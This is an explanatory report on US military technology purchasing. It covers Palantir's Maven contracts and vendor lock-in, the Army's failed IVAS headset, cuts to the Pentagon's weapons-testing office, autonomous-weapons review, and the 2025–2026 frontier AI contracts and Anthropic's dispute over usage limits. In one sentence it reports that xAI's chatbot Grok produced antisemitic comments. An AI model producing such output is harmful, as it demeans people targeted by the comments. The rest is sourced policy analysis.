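Sources disagree about who owns the Smart System. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, calls it government-owned software that Palantir developed. Stanley called it "Palantir's software-as-a-service product", meaning that customers pay for access to software the supplier maintains. Stanley's account fits the evidence better, because the Pentagon has paid for licenses and Palantir's documentation describes the system as "powered by the Palantir Platform". Terrill may have meant that the government owns the program rather than the code.

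Maven combines the military's own sensor data with image-recognition models produced by the geospatial agency. Palantir supplies the platform that joins them and the tools for using language models. If the Pentagon changed suppliers, it would keep its video and satellite images but would have to reconnect every source and rebuild the procedures that units had set up inside the software. It is unclear who owns those procedures.

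Palantir says its platform is open to other companies' products. When it won its large contract in 2024, Shannon Clark, its head of defense growth, said Palantir wanted to connect any new sensor or AI tool the government might buy. This gives the Pentagon more choice over the parts attached to the platform, but it does not make the platform easier to replace, and each new connection adds to what a successor would have to rebuild.

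### The contracts from 2024 to 2027

The table lists the main decisions after the 2017 start and the reasons given for each.

| Date | Decision | Who made it | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | $480 million contract over five years, for five regional and functional commands and the Joint Staff | The Pentagon, with the Army as buyer | A prototype tried by a limited number of users was ready for wider use |
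| September 2024 | Contract of about $100 million to extend access | The Army Research Laboratory | Demand from users, according to Palantir |
| May 2025 | Contract ceiling raised to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 | The Pentagon | Expected future demand |
| July 2025 | Agreement for up to $10 billion of Palantir products over ten years | The Army | Lower prices and faster buying |
| March 2026 | Order to make the Smart System a program of record | Feinberg | Its importance to a plan for connecting sensors, weapons and commanders |
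| 2027 budget | Request of $2.3 billion for the Smart System and a related program, the Joint Fires Network | The Pentagon, subject to Congress | The same plan |

A ceiling is the most that officials may order under a contract, so these sums do not show what the Pentagon has spent. Adding them together would count some contracts twice, because the later arrangements absorb earlier ones.

The May 2024 contract turned an experiment into a product. The Pentagon had used the system in its exercises for linking forces, and Clark said the contract was "bringing this to production", as Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*. GovConWire described the smaller contract that September as a way to widen access to the existing software. Palantir itself attributed the expansion to demand, according to Intelligence Community News' *Palantir expands Maven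 Smart System*. The company is well placed to know how many people are asking for accounts, but it also had an interest in making that claim.

The Army's agreement with Palantir of July 31, 2025, replaced 75 contracts and covers much more than Maven. According to the U.S. Army (2025), it brings volume discounts, removes resellers' fees and does not commit the Army to spend anything. These are real benefits, since 75 separate contracts involving one company's products are expensive to manage and give the buyer little bargaining power. Defense One's *The Army's giant data deal with Palantir is a harbinger* (2025) quotes the Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, as saying the agreement would be "one of many enterprise licensing agreements".

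The Army solicited bids online and received one, according to the contract notice in EnvZone's *$10B Contract Transitions Palantir's Existing Work Under Unified Army Agreement* (2025). The notice describes a move of Palantir's existing work to a new contract, so it is hard to see who else could have bid. Four months earlier, the Army had cancelled Modern Software Development, a planned $10 billion software purchase, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy* (2025). The two were not direct substitutes, but a company that had been preparing for the cancelled contract could offer the same services through Palantir's agreement only if Palantir hired it.

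The 1994 law that Palantir used to win its 2016 lawsuit favors this kind of purchase, but it also requires officials to survey the market. An agreement with one company makes that company's product the quickest to order, so officials have less reason to do so.

### The order of March 2026

In a four-page memo on March 9, Feinberg told officials to complete the change by September 30, the end of the fiscal year. His nearly two dozen instructions included moving the Smart System's administration from the geospatial agency to the AI office and all its contracts to the Army agreement. Virginia Burger of the Project On Government Oversight said in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* that the new status puts the system in "as permanent a position as a program can get".

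Feinberg justified the order mainly by Maven's importance to Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the Pentagon's long-running plan to connect all its sensors, weapons and commanders, along with allies' forces. According to CSIS, the GAO found in April 2025 that the Pentagon still lacked a framework to guide the plan and had yet to set concrete goals and track progress toward them. Without such goals, officials can't easily show that Maven serves the plan better than another product would. Neither CSIS nor DefenseScoop mentions any comparison with rival software in its account of the memo.

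The Air Force at least wrote a requirements document for the tanker lease, though its officials tailored it to the Boeing 767. Feinberg's order gave permanent status to a named company's product, which leaves less room to ask whether the requirement favors that company.

He also promised that the new status would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). By then, US forces were already using the system to choose targets in Iran, so the commitment to keep it came before the testing regime meant to support it. The memo also made the Pentagon's research and engineering office responsible for authorizing the system to run on military networks. That office also helps steer the transition and can change deadlines if a task would interfere with delivery to the troops.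 This arrangement makes sense during a war, but it puts the office responsible for spreading the software in charge of accepting its security risks.

Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer who studies military AI at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought the change made bureaucratic sense. The military services had not organized formal training or enough computing power for Maven because they wait for a program of record before doing so. Army trainers were having trouble keeping up. Mike Clowser, who leads the U.S. Army's training plan for Maven, said the Army was fielding it "so fast" that training had to happen as quickly as possible.

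Probasco also thought that Palantir had wanted the new status and that it "wasn't necessary". In her view, Maven grew so quickly because it had very little structure, and a formal program might stifle the innovation that made it popular. Stanley similarly told Congress that traditional programs of record were built for scale but not for speed.

### Whether the change took effect

Senior officials praised Maven at a conference on September 22, eight days before the deadline. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported the instruction to make it a program of record but no announcement that the work was finished. Two months later, the Pentagon would not say who was running the program. Its AI office had been renamed the Super Intelligence Office under a presidential order on terminology, and the office's website listed only two leaders. An unnamed source said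 that Army Colonel Molly Solsbury was no longer Maven's director and that several other senior posts were vacant (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

Maven's formal status has not been publicly confirmed, and part of it depends on funding from Congress. But its use kept spreading. From October 1, a new license opened the system to every Marine Corps command, including the reserves. The previous license had covered only certain units on one classified network.

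### What the performance figures show

The Pentagon's strongest evidence that Maven works comes from the war with Iran. Stanley told Congress in May 2026 that "the question now is not whether it works," and that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets. At the September conference he gave the figure as 13,000 in 38 days. CSIS reported that Maven helped forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before.

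These numbers are good evidence that the software copes with heavy use, but weaker evidence of how much it contributed, because the number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are available. They do not show whether the targets were what analysts thought they were, whether strikes harmed civilians who should have been spared, or whether destroying the targets mattered to the war. Stanley said that targeting had gone from days to seconds, and later in the same statement that synchronizing it across the Middle East had gone from weeks to hours. These figures may refer to different steps, but he did not explain which.

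CSIS considers a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024 the most striking public measure of Maven's performance. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The result is impressive, but it compares an exercise with a war fought twenty years earlier, and other improvements in sensors and communications came in between. It also compares Maven with an old way of working rather than with a competitor's modern software.

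Stanley worked on the project years earlier, which helps him explain the system. It also gives him a personal interest in the project's reputation, so he is not an independent judge of it. Before returning to the Pentagon, he worked at Amazon Web Services, the cloud company, according to CDAO's *Leadership* page. A former senior defense official called his March demonstration an "extended Palantir commercial".

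### Demand or dependence

One reading of this history is that Maven spread because users found it worked. It spread through exercises and commands before anyone required them to use it, and every combatant command was using it by the time of Feinberg's memo, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The number of users rose from a reported 20,000 in May 2025 to more than 100,000 in September 2026. "Maven is popular," Probasco said, and she thought it was growing because people liked it. The Marine Corps counted about 5,500 Marines who used it in one month, which is a better measure of use than the number of accounts.

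The growth figures are somewhat inconsistent. Palantir claimed that the number of users had doubled every six months for more than two years. CSIS calculated that this implied about 80,000 users by May 2026, but Stanley told Congress that month that there were "over 50 thousand". Either Palantir's claim was too high or Stanley was using an old figure. The number still grew about fivefold in 16 months.

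The AI office's payments for licenses also make demand hard to interpret. A command that gets Maven without spending its own budget may be glad to have it, but its enthusiasm is weaker evidence of demand than a decision to buy Maven instead of something else would be.

In the other reading, early use and licensing tied the military to Palantir before officials had formally compared it with rivals. Vendor lock-in can build up as each unit adds its data and habits to the same platform, even if the product is good and officials are honest. Stanley said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). The Marine Corps now files its situation reports through a Maven application. A unit that joins in 2026 may do so partly because everyone it reports to already uses Maven, so recent growth is weaker evidence of quality than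 the growth of 2023 and 2024.

Successful use also creates new needs that the same supplier can fill. Faster targeting uses up munitions faster, and Stanley said the war with Iran had shown that the Pentagon needed a better view of its stocks. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Maven now handles data on logistics, readiness and budgets. Feinberg's "Funding Palantir" memo in August dealt with Palantir's work on munitions production. Each extension may be sensible, but it also makes the company harder to replace.

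The former senior official who criticized the demonstration worried most that Palantir would next make Maven the main platform for command and control. "That would lock them in for a decade," the official said. The official favored Feinberg's proposals overall, including a single manager for the wider plan, because someone would then be accountable. Burger was more concerned about politics, noting that Palantir's chairman, Peter Thiel, is close to the vice president. That is a reason to examine the decisions, but not evidence that Thiel affected any of them.

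Demand and dependence are compatible explanations for Maven's growth, and the evidence partly supports both. Demand better explains the early growth, since units adopted a prototype that had no guaranteed future. Dependence explains more of what has happened since 2025, as older systems disappeared and officials moved purchases into a contract for one company's products. A good tool can create lock-in faster than a poor one because more people build their work around it.

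### The record that would decide

Most of the relevant records would be in the Pentagon's files. The most useful would be a dated analysis of alternatives for the Smart System. If officials compared the system with other companies' products before May 2024 and judged it the best, the argument that the Pentagon was locked in would be much weaker. An analysis completed only after the March 2026 memo would do little to weaken that argument, because the decision had already been made.

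Test results would also help, especially from a trial like the Army's 2018 comparison of Palantir's and Raytheon's products at Fort Bliss. In an equivalent trial for Maven, analysts would use each of two or three systems to look for the same targets in the same sensor data. Testers would count wrong labels and missed targets as well as the minutes saved, in poor weather and against an enemy using decoys. Users who have only compared Maven with eight separate screens cannot know whether it is better than its rivals, but such a trial would show this.

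To measure the Pentagon's dependence on Palantir, officials would need the license terms for data, connections and unit-built procedures, and the price per user at each renewal. They could also ask another company to rebuild one command's working setup from the data the Pentagon is entitled to take if it leaves Palantir, and record the time and cost. If the job took a few weeks, the Pentagon could safely keep Maven for as long as it remained the best tool. If it took two years, Palantir would have little reason to lower its price at the next renewal.

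## The Army's headset and the Pentagon's weapons testers

Nobody has published a trial of Maven against the alternatives. The Army did run such a trial for another large technology purchase, an augmented-reality headset from Microsoft that lays digital information over a soldier's view. In 2022 an infantry company did better on missions with its existing equipment than with the headset. The Army still bought almost 10,000 headsets that it will never issue to combat units.

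### From HoloLens to the infantry

Microsoft developed the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, or IVAS, from its commercial HoloLens headset. The soldier wears a see-through display with thermal and low-light cameras, a small computer, a radio and three batteries. The display can show a compass, information about the surroundings and the picture from the soldier's rifle sight.

The Army itself defined the need, and did so broadly. Its planners worried that enemies could find and shoot at American infantry before being noticed. They listed seven qualities that new equipment should improve, including communications, mobility and training, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022). The Army tried to improve all seven with one device and planned to buy 121,500 units.

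Official records list two agreements for the headset, although several accounts, including that of Toh and Ayoub, date a $22 billion contract to 2018. The 2019 edition of DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, from the Pentagon test office's annual report, dates the first agreement to November 2018. It was an other transaction agreement for prototypes, worth $479.2 million, according to Chatterjee (2018), who reported that other technology companies had also bid. The Army signed the far larger production agreement on March 26, 2021, according to *IVAS Production Contract Award* (2021), a press release from PEO Soldier, the office that buys soldiers' equipment. That agreement was worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years, according to Gill (2021) in *Army awards Microsoft contract worth up to $21.9B for IVAS*.

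By then the Army had permission to buy. In December 2020 the Pentagon's acquisition chief authorized up to 10,000 headsets, on condition that the Army fix the problems found in the previous version and verify the fixes. The headset was on a fast track called the middle tier of acquisition, for products the military hopes to develop and field within a few years. The Pentagon's testing instruction describes early trials in such programs as a chance to "fly before you buy". The Army did hold early trials, but the operational trial that would inform its decision to issue the headset was still a year and a half away.

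On the day the Army announced the production agreement, Microsoft (2021), the supplier, wrote that the headset would "keep Soldiers safer and make them more effective". Nobody had yet compared the finished headset with soldiers' existing equipment on a realistic mission.

### A measure without a pass mark

The Army developed the headset using a method it called Soldier Centered Design. Soldiers tried each version and answered surveys, and engineers used the answers to change the next one. Officials wanted the program's success to depend on whether soldiers accepted the headset.

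In April 2022 the Inspector General reported that officials had never decided how much acceptance the headset needed from soldiers. Army Futures Command, which works on modernization, took acceptance to mean "a Soldier doing their job better and quicker using IVAS", but nobody had turned that into a number. If 60 percent of the soldiers in a trial had recommended the headset, officials could have disagreed about whether the result was encouraging or alarming. The auditors warned that the Army might waste up to $21.88 billion on a system that soldiers did not want to use.

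The Army's acquisition chief objected to that figure because it was a ceiling that included possible sales to other services and foreign governments. He also pointed out that soldiers had at first disliked night vision goggles, machine guns and the vehicles that replaced horses. He argued that soldiers' opinions depend on fatigue, weather and familiarity with the old equipment. He rejected a general rule on acceptance levels because programs differ.

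He was right about the ceiling, since the Army eventually spent about 8 percent of it. He also had a point about new equipment, because an army that bought only what its soldiers already liked would modernize slowly. But the auditors wanted each program to choose its own minimum, not one standard for everything. Officials who choose a minimum before a trial will find it harder to explain away a poor result.

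### The trial at Fort Bragg

The Army held the operational trial in May and June 2022 at Fort Bragg in North Carolina. According to the 2022 edition of DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, an infantry company carried out two 72-hour missions with the headset and one with its usual equipment. Soldiers also fired live ammunition on three ranges, first individually from a fixed position, then in moving pairs, then as squads. They did this by day and night, with and without the headset.

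The Army company accomplished its three-day missions more successfully with its usual equipment than with the headset. On the firing range for pairs, soldiers wearing the headset hit fewer targets and took longer to engage them. Most soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as nausea, headaches, eyestrain, neck strain or disorientation. More than 80 percent of those who felt discomfort had symptoms in under three hours, according to Stars and Stripes (2022).

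Soldiers also complained that the headset performed poorly in low light and made it hard to tell friend from foe, which could lead them to shoot a comrade.

The soldiers were used to the old equipment, which gave it an advantage in the trial. With more practice, they might have shot better while wearing the headset. But practice would not have improved the cameras, and earlier trials had found the same weaknesses in low light, display quality and field of vision.

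The Army restricted the full 79-page report. The public learned its main results from a summary by the test office's director and from the office's annual report.

### Almost 10,000 headsets in storage

After the trial the Army changed its plan. It would take 5,000 headsets of version 1.0, the one it had just tested, with better reliability, and 5,000 of version 1.1, with a better low-light sensor. A redesigned version 1.2 would follow for full production.

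The headset had drawn warnings from Congress, the auditors and the testers. Janes (2021) and the Inspector General describe the two steps Congress took.

| Warning | What the Army did |
|---|---|
| Congress cut $235 million from the 2021 budget for the headset, partly because the Army planned to buy many before an operational test | Signed the production agreement |
| Congress froze $350 million in 2022 until the Army had completed an operational test | Held the trial at Fort Bragg |
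| The Inspector General asked for a minimum level of user acceptance | Agreed only in part |
| DOT&E advised the Army to fix the faults, verify the fixes and revise its test plans for versions 1.1 and 1.2 | Bought version 1.1 without an operational test and skipped a planned assessment of version 1.2 |

The only warning that clearly changed the Army's course was the one that held back money until a test took place.

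The Army had bought almost 10,000 headsets when the purchase ended in December 2025, and all are now obsolete, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). The Army cannot update them or reuse their components, because the program did not design the system with swappable parts. Army officials later called the headsets' reliability "not acceptable", but the Army had already bought them when it decided not to issue them, according to Task & Purpose's *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won’t use them*.

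The whole program cost about $1.8 billion, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026). GAO's software figures imply that about $1.3 billion of this was spent on the versions now in storage and most of the rest on version 1.2.

The Army received about 400 version 1.2 headsets, and troops have used some on the border with Mexico. The GAO found that this version had not adequately fixed the poor performance in low light or the weight on soldiers' helmets. Army spokesperson Ellen Lovett said it had improved the sensors and reliability enough but would have cost too much to produce in large numbers. So the testers probably helped prevent the purchase of another 110,000 headsets, but the price may have mattered as much as their findings.

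The published audits fault the Army's management and do not accuse Microsoft of hiding anything. Carmen Malone, who audits Pentagon purchases for the Inspector General, told a House hearing in June 2026 that the Army's fast-moving requirements had led the program to adopt immature technology, which resulted in redesigns, delays and higher costs. Future Combat Systems had followed a similar course, but Boeing helped manage that program. Microsoft had no such role in the headset program, which suggests that a buyer can make this mistake largely by itself.

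### Anduril's turn

In April 2025 the Army approved transferring the contract from Microsoft to Anduril. The Senate confirmed Michael Obadal, the former Anduril director, as under secretary of the Army five months later, so he did not make that decision in office. The Army then replaced the program with a new one, Soldier Borne Mission Command. That September Anduril announced a $159 million prototype award and Rivet, a start-up, announced one of $195 million, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards more than $350M in contracts for Soldier Borne Mission Command* (2025). The Army also chose Elbit Systems of America.

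Anduril's first design used display glasses developed with Meta and the eyewear brand Oakley, and a bar of night sensors that folded down over them. (Andrew Bosworth of Meta is one of the executives advising the Army through Detachment 201, but there is no public evidence that he had any part in the headset program.) Quay Barnett, who runs the Anduril division responsible, said in August 2026 that the company did not think the design was "the right solution for nighttime use", according to DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army's Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026). The government approved a new design with a digital night display. Anduril is to deliver 170 prototypes, and testing should begin in late January or early February 2027. Barnett said the Army might choose a company for production in fiscal year 2028, about ten years after Microsoft's first award.

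Rivet's chief executive told Terrill (2026, *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses*) that the company had delivered the first 70 prototypes of its rugged smart glasses by October 2026.

This approach has advantages over the first one. Several companies are competing, and soldiers are trying early versions before the Army commits to production. The GAO thought the Army's plan for continuous trials followed good practice. The Army also says it wants a modular design this time, so it can add capabilities later.

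The companies still influence what the Army decides it needs. Anduril is spending its own money on voice control and on sensors that, in Barnett's words, "are not spec'd into the program" but that the company thinks soldiers will need. Anduril may be right, and the Army risks nothing by looking at them. But if soldiers like the sensors in a trial, officials may write them into the requirement, and Rivet would then have to match something Anduril had already built.

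Anduril has already built factory capacity for thousands of headsets. The account of a trial with Army Rangers in the summer of 2026 came from Anduril, which was waiting for the Army's permission to quote the Rangers.

### The office that judges the tests

The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, or DOT&E, approves the test plans for important programs, observes the trials that the services run and writes its own assessment. A service that has spent years developing a product wants it to pass, so Congress gave the job of judging it to an office outside the services.

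Congress created the Pentagon's weapons testing office in 1983, after M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Army's Sergeant York antiaircraft gun had failed in tests, according to the Project On Government Oversight's fact sheet *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*. Three years later, after a dispute over unrealistic tests of the Bradley fighting vehicle, Congress added live-fire testing, which examines how well a vehicle and its crew survive a hit.

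The law protects the office's independence in several ways. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent. The director can give the defense secretary an opinion without anyone else's approval, and sends an annual report to both the secretary and Congress. Congress and the public can therefore learn of a failed trial even if the service that ran it would rather keep it quiet, as happened with the headset.

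The office cannot stop a purchase by itself because its director only advises, while the secretary, the services and Congress decide. It can cite the testing law, as it did against the Boeing tanker lease, but that law covers major programs, and the headset's fast track gave the Army more flexibility.

### The 2025 cuts

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by more than half. It had 82 civilians and 12 military personnel, and after the cut it would have 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times (2025). Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

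Much of that saving would presumably come from contractors. The office relied on 100 to 200 contract staff, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025). Hegseth's memo ordered their support to end within seven days, DefenseScoop reported. POGO says such contractors had filled gaps in the staff's expertise. An office that watches trials of ships, missiles and machine-learning software needs specialists in each, and it is hard to keep them all on a staff of 46.

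The charge that DOT&E is redundant has some truth. The Army's own test command supported the trial at Fort Bragg and might have found the same faults without DOT&E. But the Army then restricted the detailed report. Without an outside office, Congress would have had to rely more on the Army for the results, and the public might not have seen them at all.

The office also cut the number of programs whose operational testing it oversees from 251 to 152 by the end of July 2025, a reduction of 39 percent. POGO noted that the change came on the day of the confirmation hearing for Amy Henninger, the nominee for director, who declined to promise to oversee programs at Congress's request. The programs removed included the Army's new rifle, the first wholly new standard-issue model since the M16 family, whose failures had helped lead to the office's creation.

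The most thorough outside assessment so far is GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), which a Senate committee requested. GAO found that several factors, not only the staff cuts, had contributed to the shorter list. It also raised the question of whether the office needs explicit requirements to oversee middle-tier programs, such as the headset, and other programs not classed as major. Without such a requirement, the office can leave similar programs off its list, and having fewer staff gives it a reason to do so.

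The GAO also questioned whether the Pentagon should have its own store of digital test data. The Pentagon currently depends on one that the Institute for Defense Analyses runs under contract. Testers need old data to judge whether a new version of a system is better than the last, especially for software that changes every few months.

In Congress, opposition has come mainly from Democrats. In October 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth that shrinking the office was "dangerous" and put oversight of about $74.5 billion at risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). Norcross had also proposed an amendment to the 2026 defense authorization bill that would let the office hire contractors again. Armed services committee staff received the GAO's preliminary findings in May 2026.

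### When the seller supplies the evidence

A buyer without enough testers has to rely more on what suppliers report about their own products, which can cause trouble even when the suppliers aren't lying. The GAO's 2026 assessment described an Army program to develop a new short-range air defense missile, for which Raytheon and Lockheed Martin are the main contractors. Because the Army had people who could assess the missile's critical technologies themselves, it found that some were less mature than the contractors had reported. Army officials thought the contractors might have been using a looser definition of maturity.

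Other buyers have been less able to check what they buy. In 2022 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, found that it was relying on vendors to monitor themselves. This is a particular weakness with AI models, whose performance can decline after the sale, because the company that has to report the decline would also have to pay to fix it or might lose the contract.

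Software sold as able to predict world events is even harder to judge. In November 2026 POGO investigated whether a well-connected defense AI company had misled military commands about its ability to do this, according to Federal News Network's *Did a well-connected defense AI company mislead military commands* (2026). Kyle Rempfer, who worked on the investigation, suggested that officials find a "strategic consultant" or "strategic adviser" less alarming, which may help explain how a well-connected company gets a hearing. A company's connections don't show whether its product works, and an outsider can't tell from a headline or a sales presentation either.

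A customer could test the claim without seeing the company's code. A salesperson might show that the software warned of an invasion four months ahead. That is impressive if the software issued three warnings that year, but much less so if it issued three hundred. The customer would need a record of every warning, with its date, place and stated probability, made before the outcome was known. It could then count the false alarms and missed events, and compare the software's score with those of its own analysts or a simple rule such as "next month will look like this month". The test is inexpensive, but it takes months, and someone in the military has to be responsible for keeping score.

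### The review of autonomous weapons

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, adds a check for weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase does not require a person to approve each shot.

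Under the 2023 version, senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the under secretary for policy take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. They consider whether realistic tests have shown that the weapon works as intended against an enemy who adapts, whether operators can understand and control it, and whether military lawyers have found it lawful. If engineers later change the weapon, testers must check that its safety features still work.

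Some weapons are exempt from the review, including those that attack only targets an operator has selected and certain supervised systems that defend ships or bases against incoming missiles. Maven also appears to fall outside it, because Maven is not a weapon and a person approves each target, however quickly.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the legal review must still take place. A waiver makes sense in a war, when getting a weapon sooner may save lives. In 2026 the deputy secretary was Feinberg, who was also leading the effort to buy faster. The Pentagon does not routinely publish which weapons have gone through the review or received a waiver, so outsiders can't tell how often it grants waivers.

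The directive also depends on the testing that the test office oversees. Senior reviewers read test results rather than trying out weapons themselves. If the only thorough results come from the manufacturer, their approval will rest largely on the manufacturer's evidence.

### Does testing delay useful weapons?

Slow delivery leaves troops with older equipment for longer, and the GAO calculates that major programs are now expected to take more than 12 years to deliver a first usable capability. Delays to the KC-46 tanker are one reason the Air Force has had to spend heavily on keeping its KC-135s flying. Testers do not bear the consequences of delay, and they may ask for one more trial when commanders would accept the risk. Long test plans also work poorly for a small drone whose maker changes the design every month.

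The test office had accepted part of this criticism before the cuts. In its 2022 annual report, DOT&E called for testing that shows "faster" how weapons work. It could do that by joining trials earlier and using their data instead of waiting for one large event at the end.

Eight years after the headset program began, soldiers had no headset, mainly because the Army had kept buying and redesigning a product that did not work well enough. This makes the headset a poor example of a weapon that testing delayed. The Pentagon authorized the purchase of up to 10,000 before the operational trial. The Army did postpone that trial by about nine months, from September 2021, because earlier tests had shown faults that needed fixing.

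The Army could have made this comparison earlier. It expected 600 headsets of the third prototype version in 2020, enough to equip several infantry companies, and could have sent one company out with the headset and then with its usual equipment before asking for permission to buy. If the result had matched that of the Fort Bragg trial, which took weeks, the Army would have had a strong reason to hold off on an order that cost more than $1 billion. The headsets in storage cost about as much as four years of the test office's spending, even if that spending had been the full $300 million a year that Hegseth hoped to save.

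GAO's explanation for slow programs also differs from Hegseth's. GAO mostly blames the practice of signing large development contracts before officials know whether the technology works. It found that successful companies give users a basic version early, reassess the case for each product at least every six months, and spend heavily only once they have shown that a design works. Such testing speeds up good products and stops bad ones sooner, but only if someone is prepared to act on bad results. The Army collected soldiers' opinions on the first headset throughout its development. Before soldiers try Anduril's new design in early 2027, the Army could write down which results would lead it not to buy.

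## The contracts for frontier AI models and the Anthropic dispute, 2025–2026

Companies usually want a military to use their products as widely as possible, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, tried to rule out their use for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop both limits. When it refused, the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security and turned to its competitors. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the Pentagon acted lawfully.

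A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The models in this dispute are large language models, which learn patterns from large amounts of text. They can answer questions, write code and, when connected to other software, carry out tasks on their own. The same model can summarize a budget or help choose a target, so a military that buys one has to decide which uses to allow.

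### What the Pentagon bought in 2025

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI had received its award a month earlier as an other transaction agreement for prototypes, DefenseScoop reported. The companies were to develop "agentic" tools, which carry out several steps of a task without waiting for instructions. The Pentagon did not specify which missions the tools would support (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). xAI got its award shortly after its chatbot, Grok, produced a series of antisemitic comments.

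The contract documents became public only in September 2026, when The Intercept published *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The news site had sued for the records and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The companies had agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Almost any software could meet that description, so it helps officials choose or test a product much less than a requirement would.

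All four companies also agreed to "inform" the Pentagon's strategy on frontier AI and to comment on its plans for adopting the technology. In return, they could receive briefings on military missions and threats and on the Pentagon's future AI plans. OpenAI wrote on its blog that it would help the department "identify and prototype" uses, mainly administrative ones, The Washington Times reported. Officials had therefore decided that the military needed frontier AI before they knew how it would be used, and they hired four companies that sell it to help identify uses.

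Starting with prototypes from four competitors was defensible. Few people in 2025 knew what frontier AI models could do in a military headquarters, and trying several prototypes costs far less than committing to one. Competitors can also correct one another's claims about whose model is best, but none of these four was selling an alternative to AI models.

The contracts also asked the companies to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest. She said the companies' forecasts so far had offered little evidence and stressed risks that suited the companies, such as an AI arms race. The companies know the most about what they will release next, so their forecasts are useful if someone else can check them.

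Cloud providers and the Pentagon evaluated each new version of Claude, without Anthropic's supervision, before the military approved it for use. This account comes from evidence that Anthropic submitted in court and the government did not rebut, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

### Two limits and "any lawful use"

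American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used a special version called Claude Gov, supplied through Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's usage policy, the list of things a customer agrees not to do, was looser for the Pentagon than for ordinary customers. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

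For most of this time, officials did not treat the limits as a danger. After vetting Anthropic for 18 months, the Pentagon gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025, officials approved Claude for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified data.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. From December, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, exchanged drafts and arguments by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

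Amodei defended the two limits on different grounds. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. That is a safety judgment, and a company that has watched its model fail is well placed to contribute to it. On surveillance, he argued that "AI fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways that existing law was not written to address, and warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. The warning concerns the product, but the legal argument is a view about what the law ought to be, on which an AI company has no special authority.

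On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth issued an AI strategy that extended the Pentagon's position to every contract for AI services. The contracts had to include "any lawful use" language within 180 days, and officials were to choose models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications. According to *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026), the strategy also stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is the effort to make a model act as people intend). A single rule has practical advantages, since a commander in a crisis should not have to check what each supplier's terms allow.

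Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and said Claude had "exquisite capabilities", but added that other vendors had never raised such concerns.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

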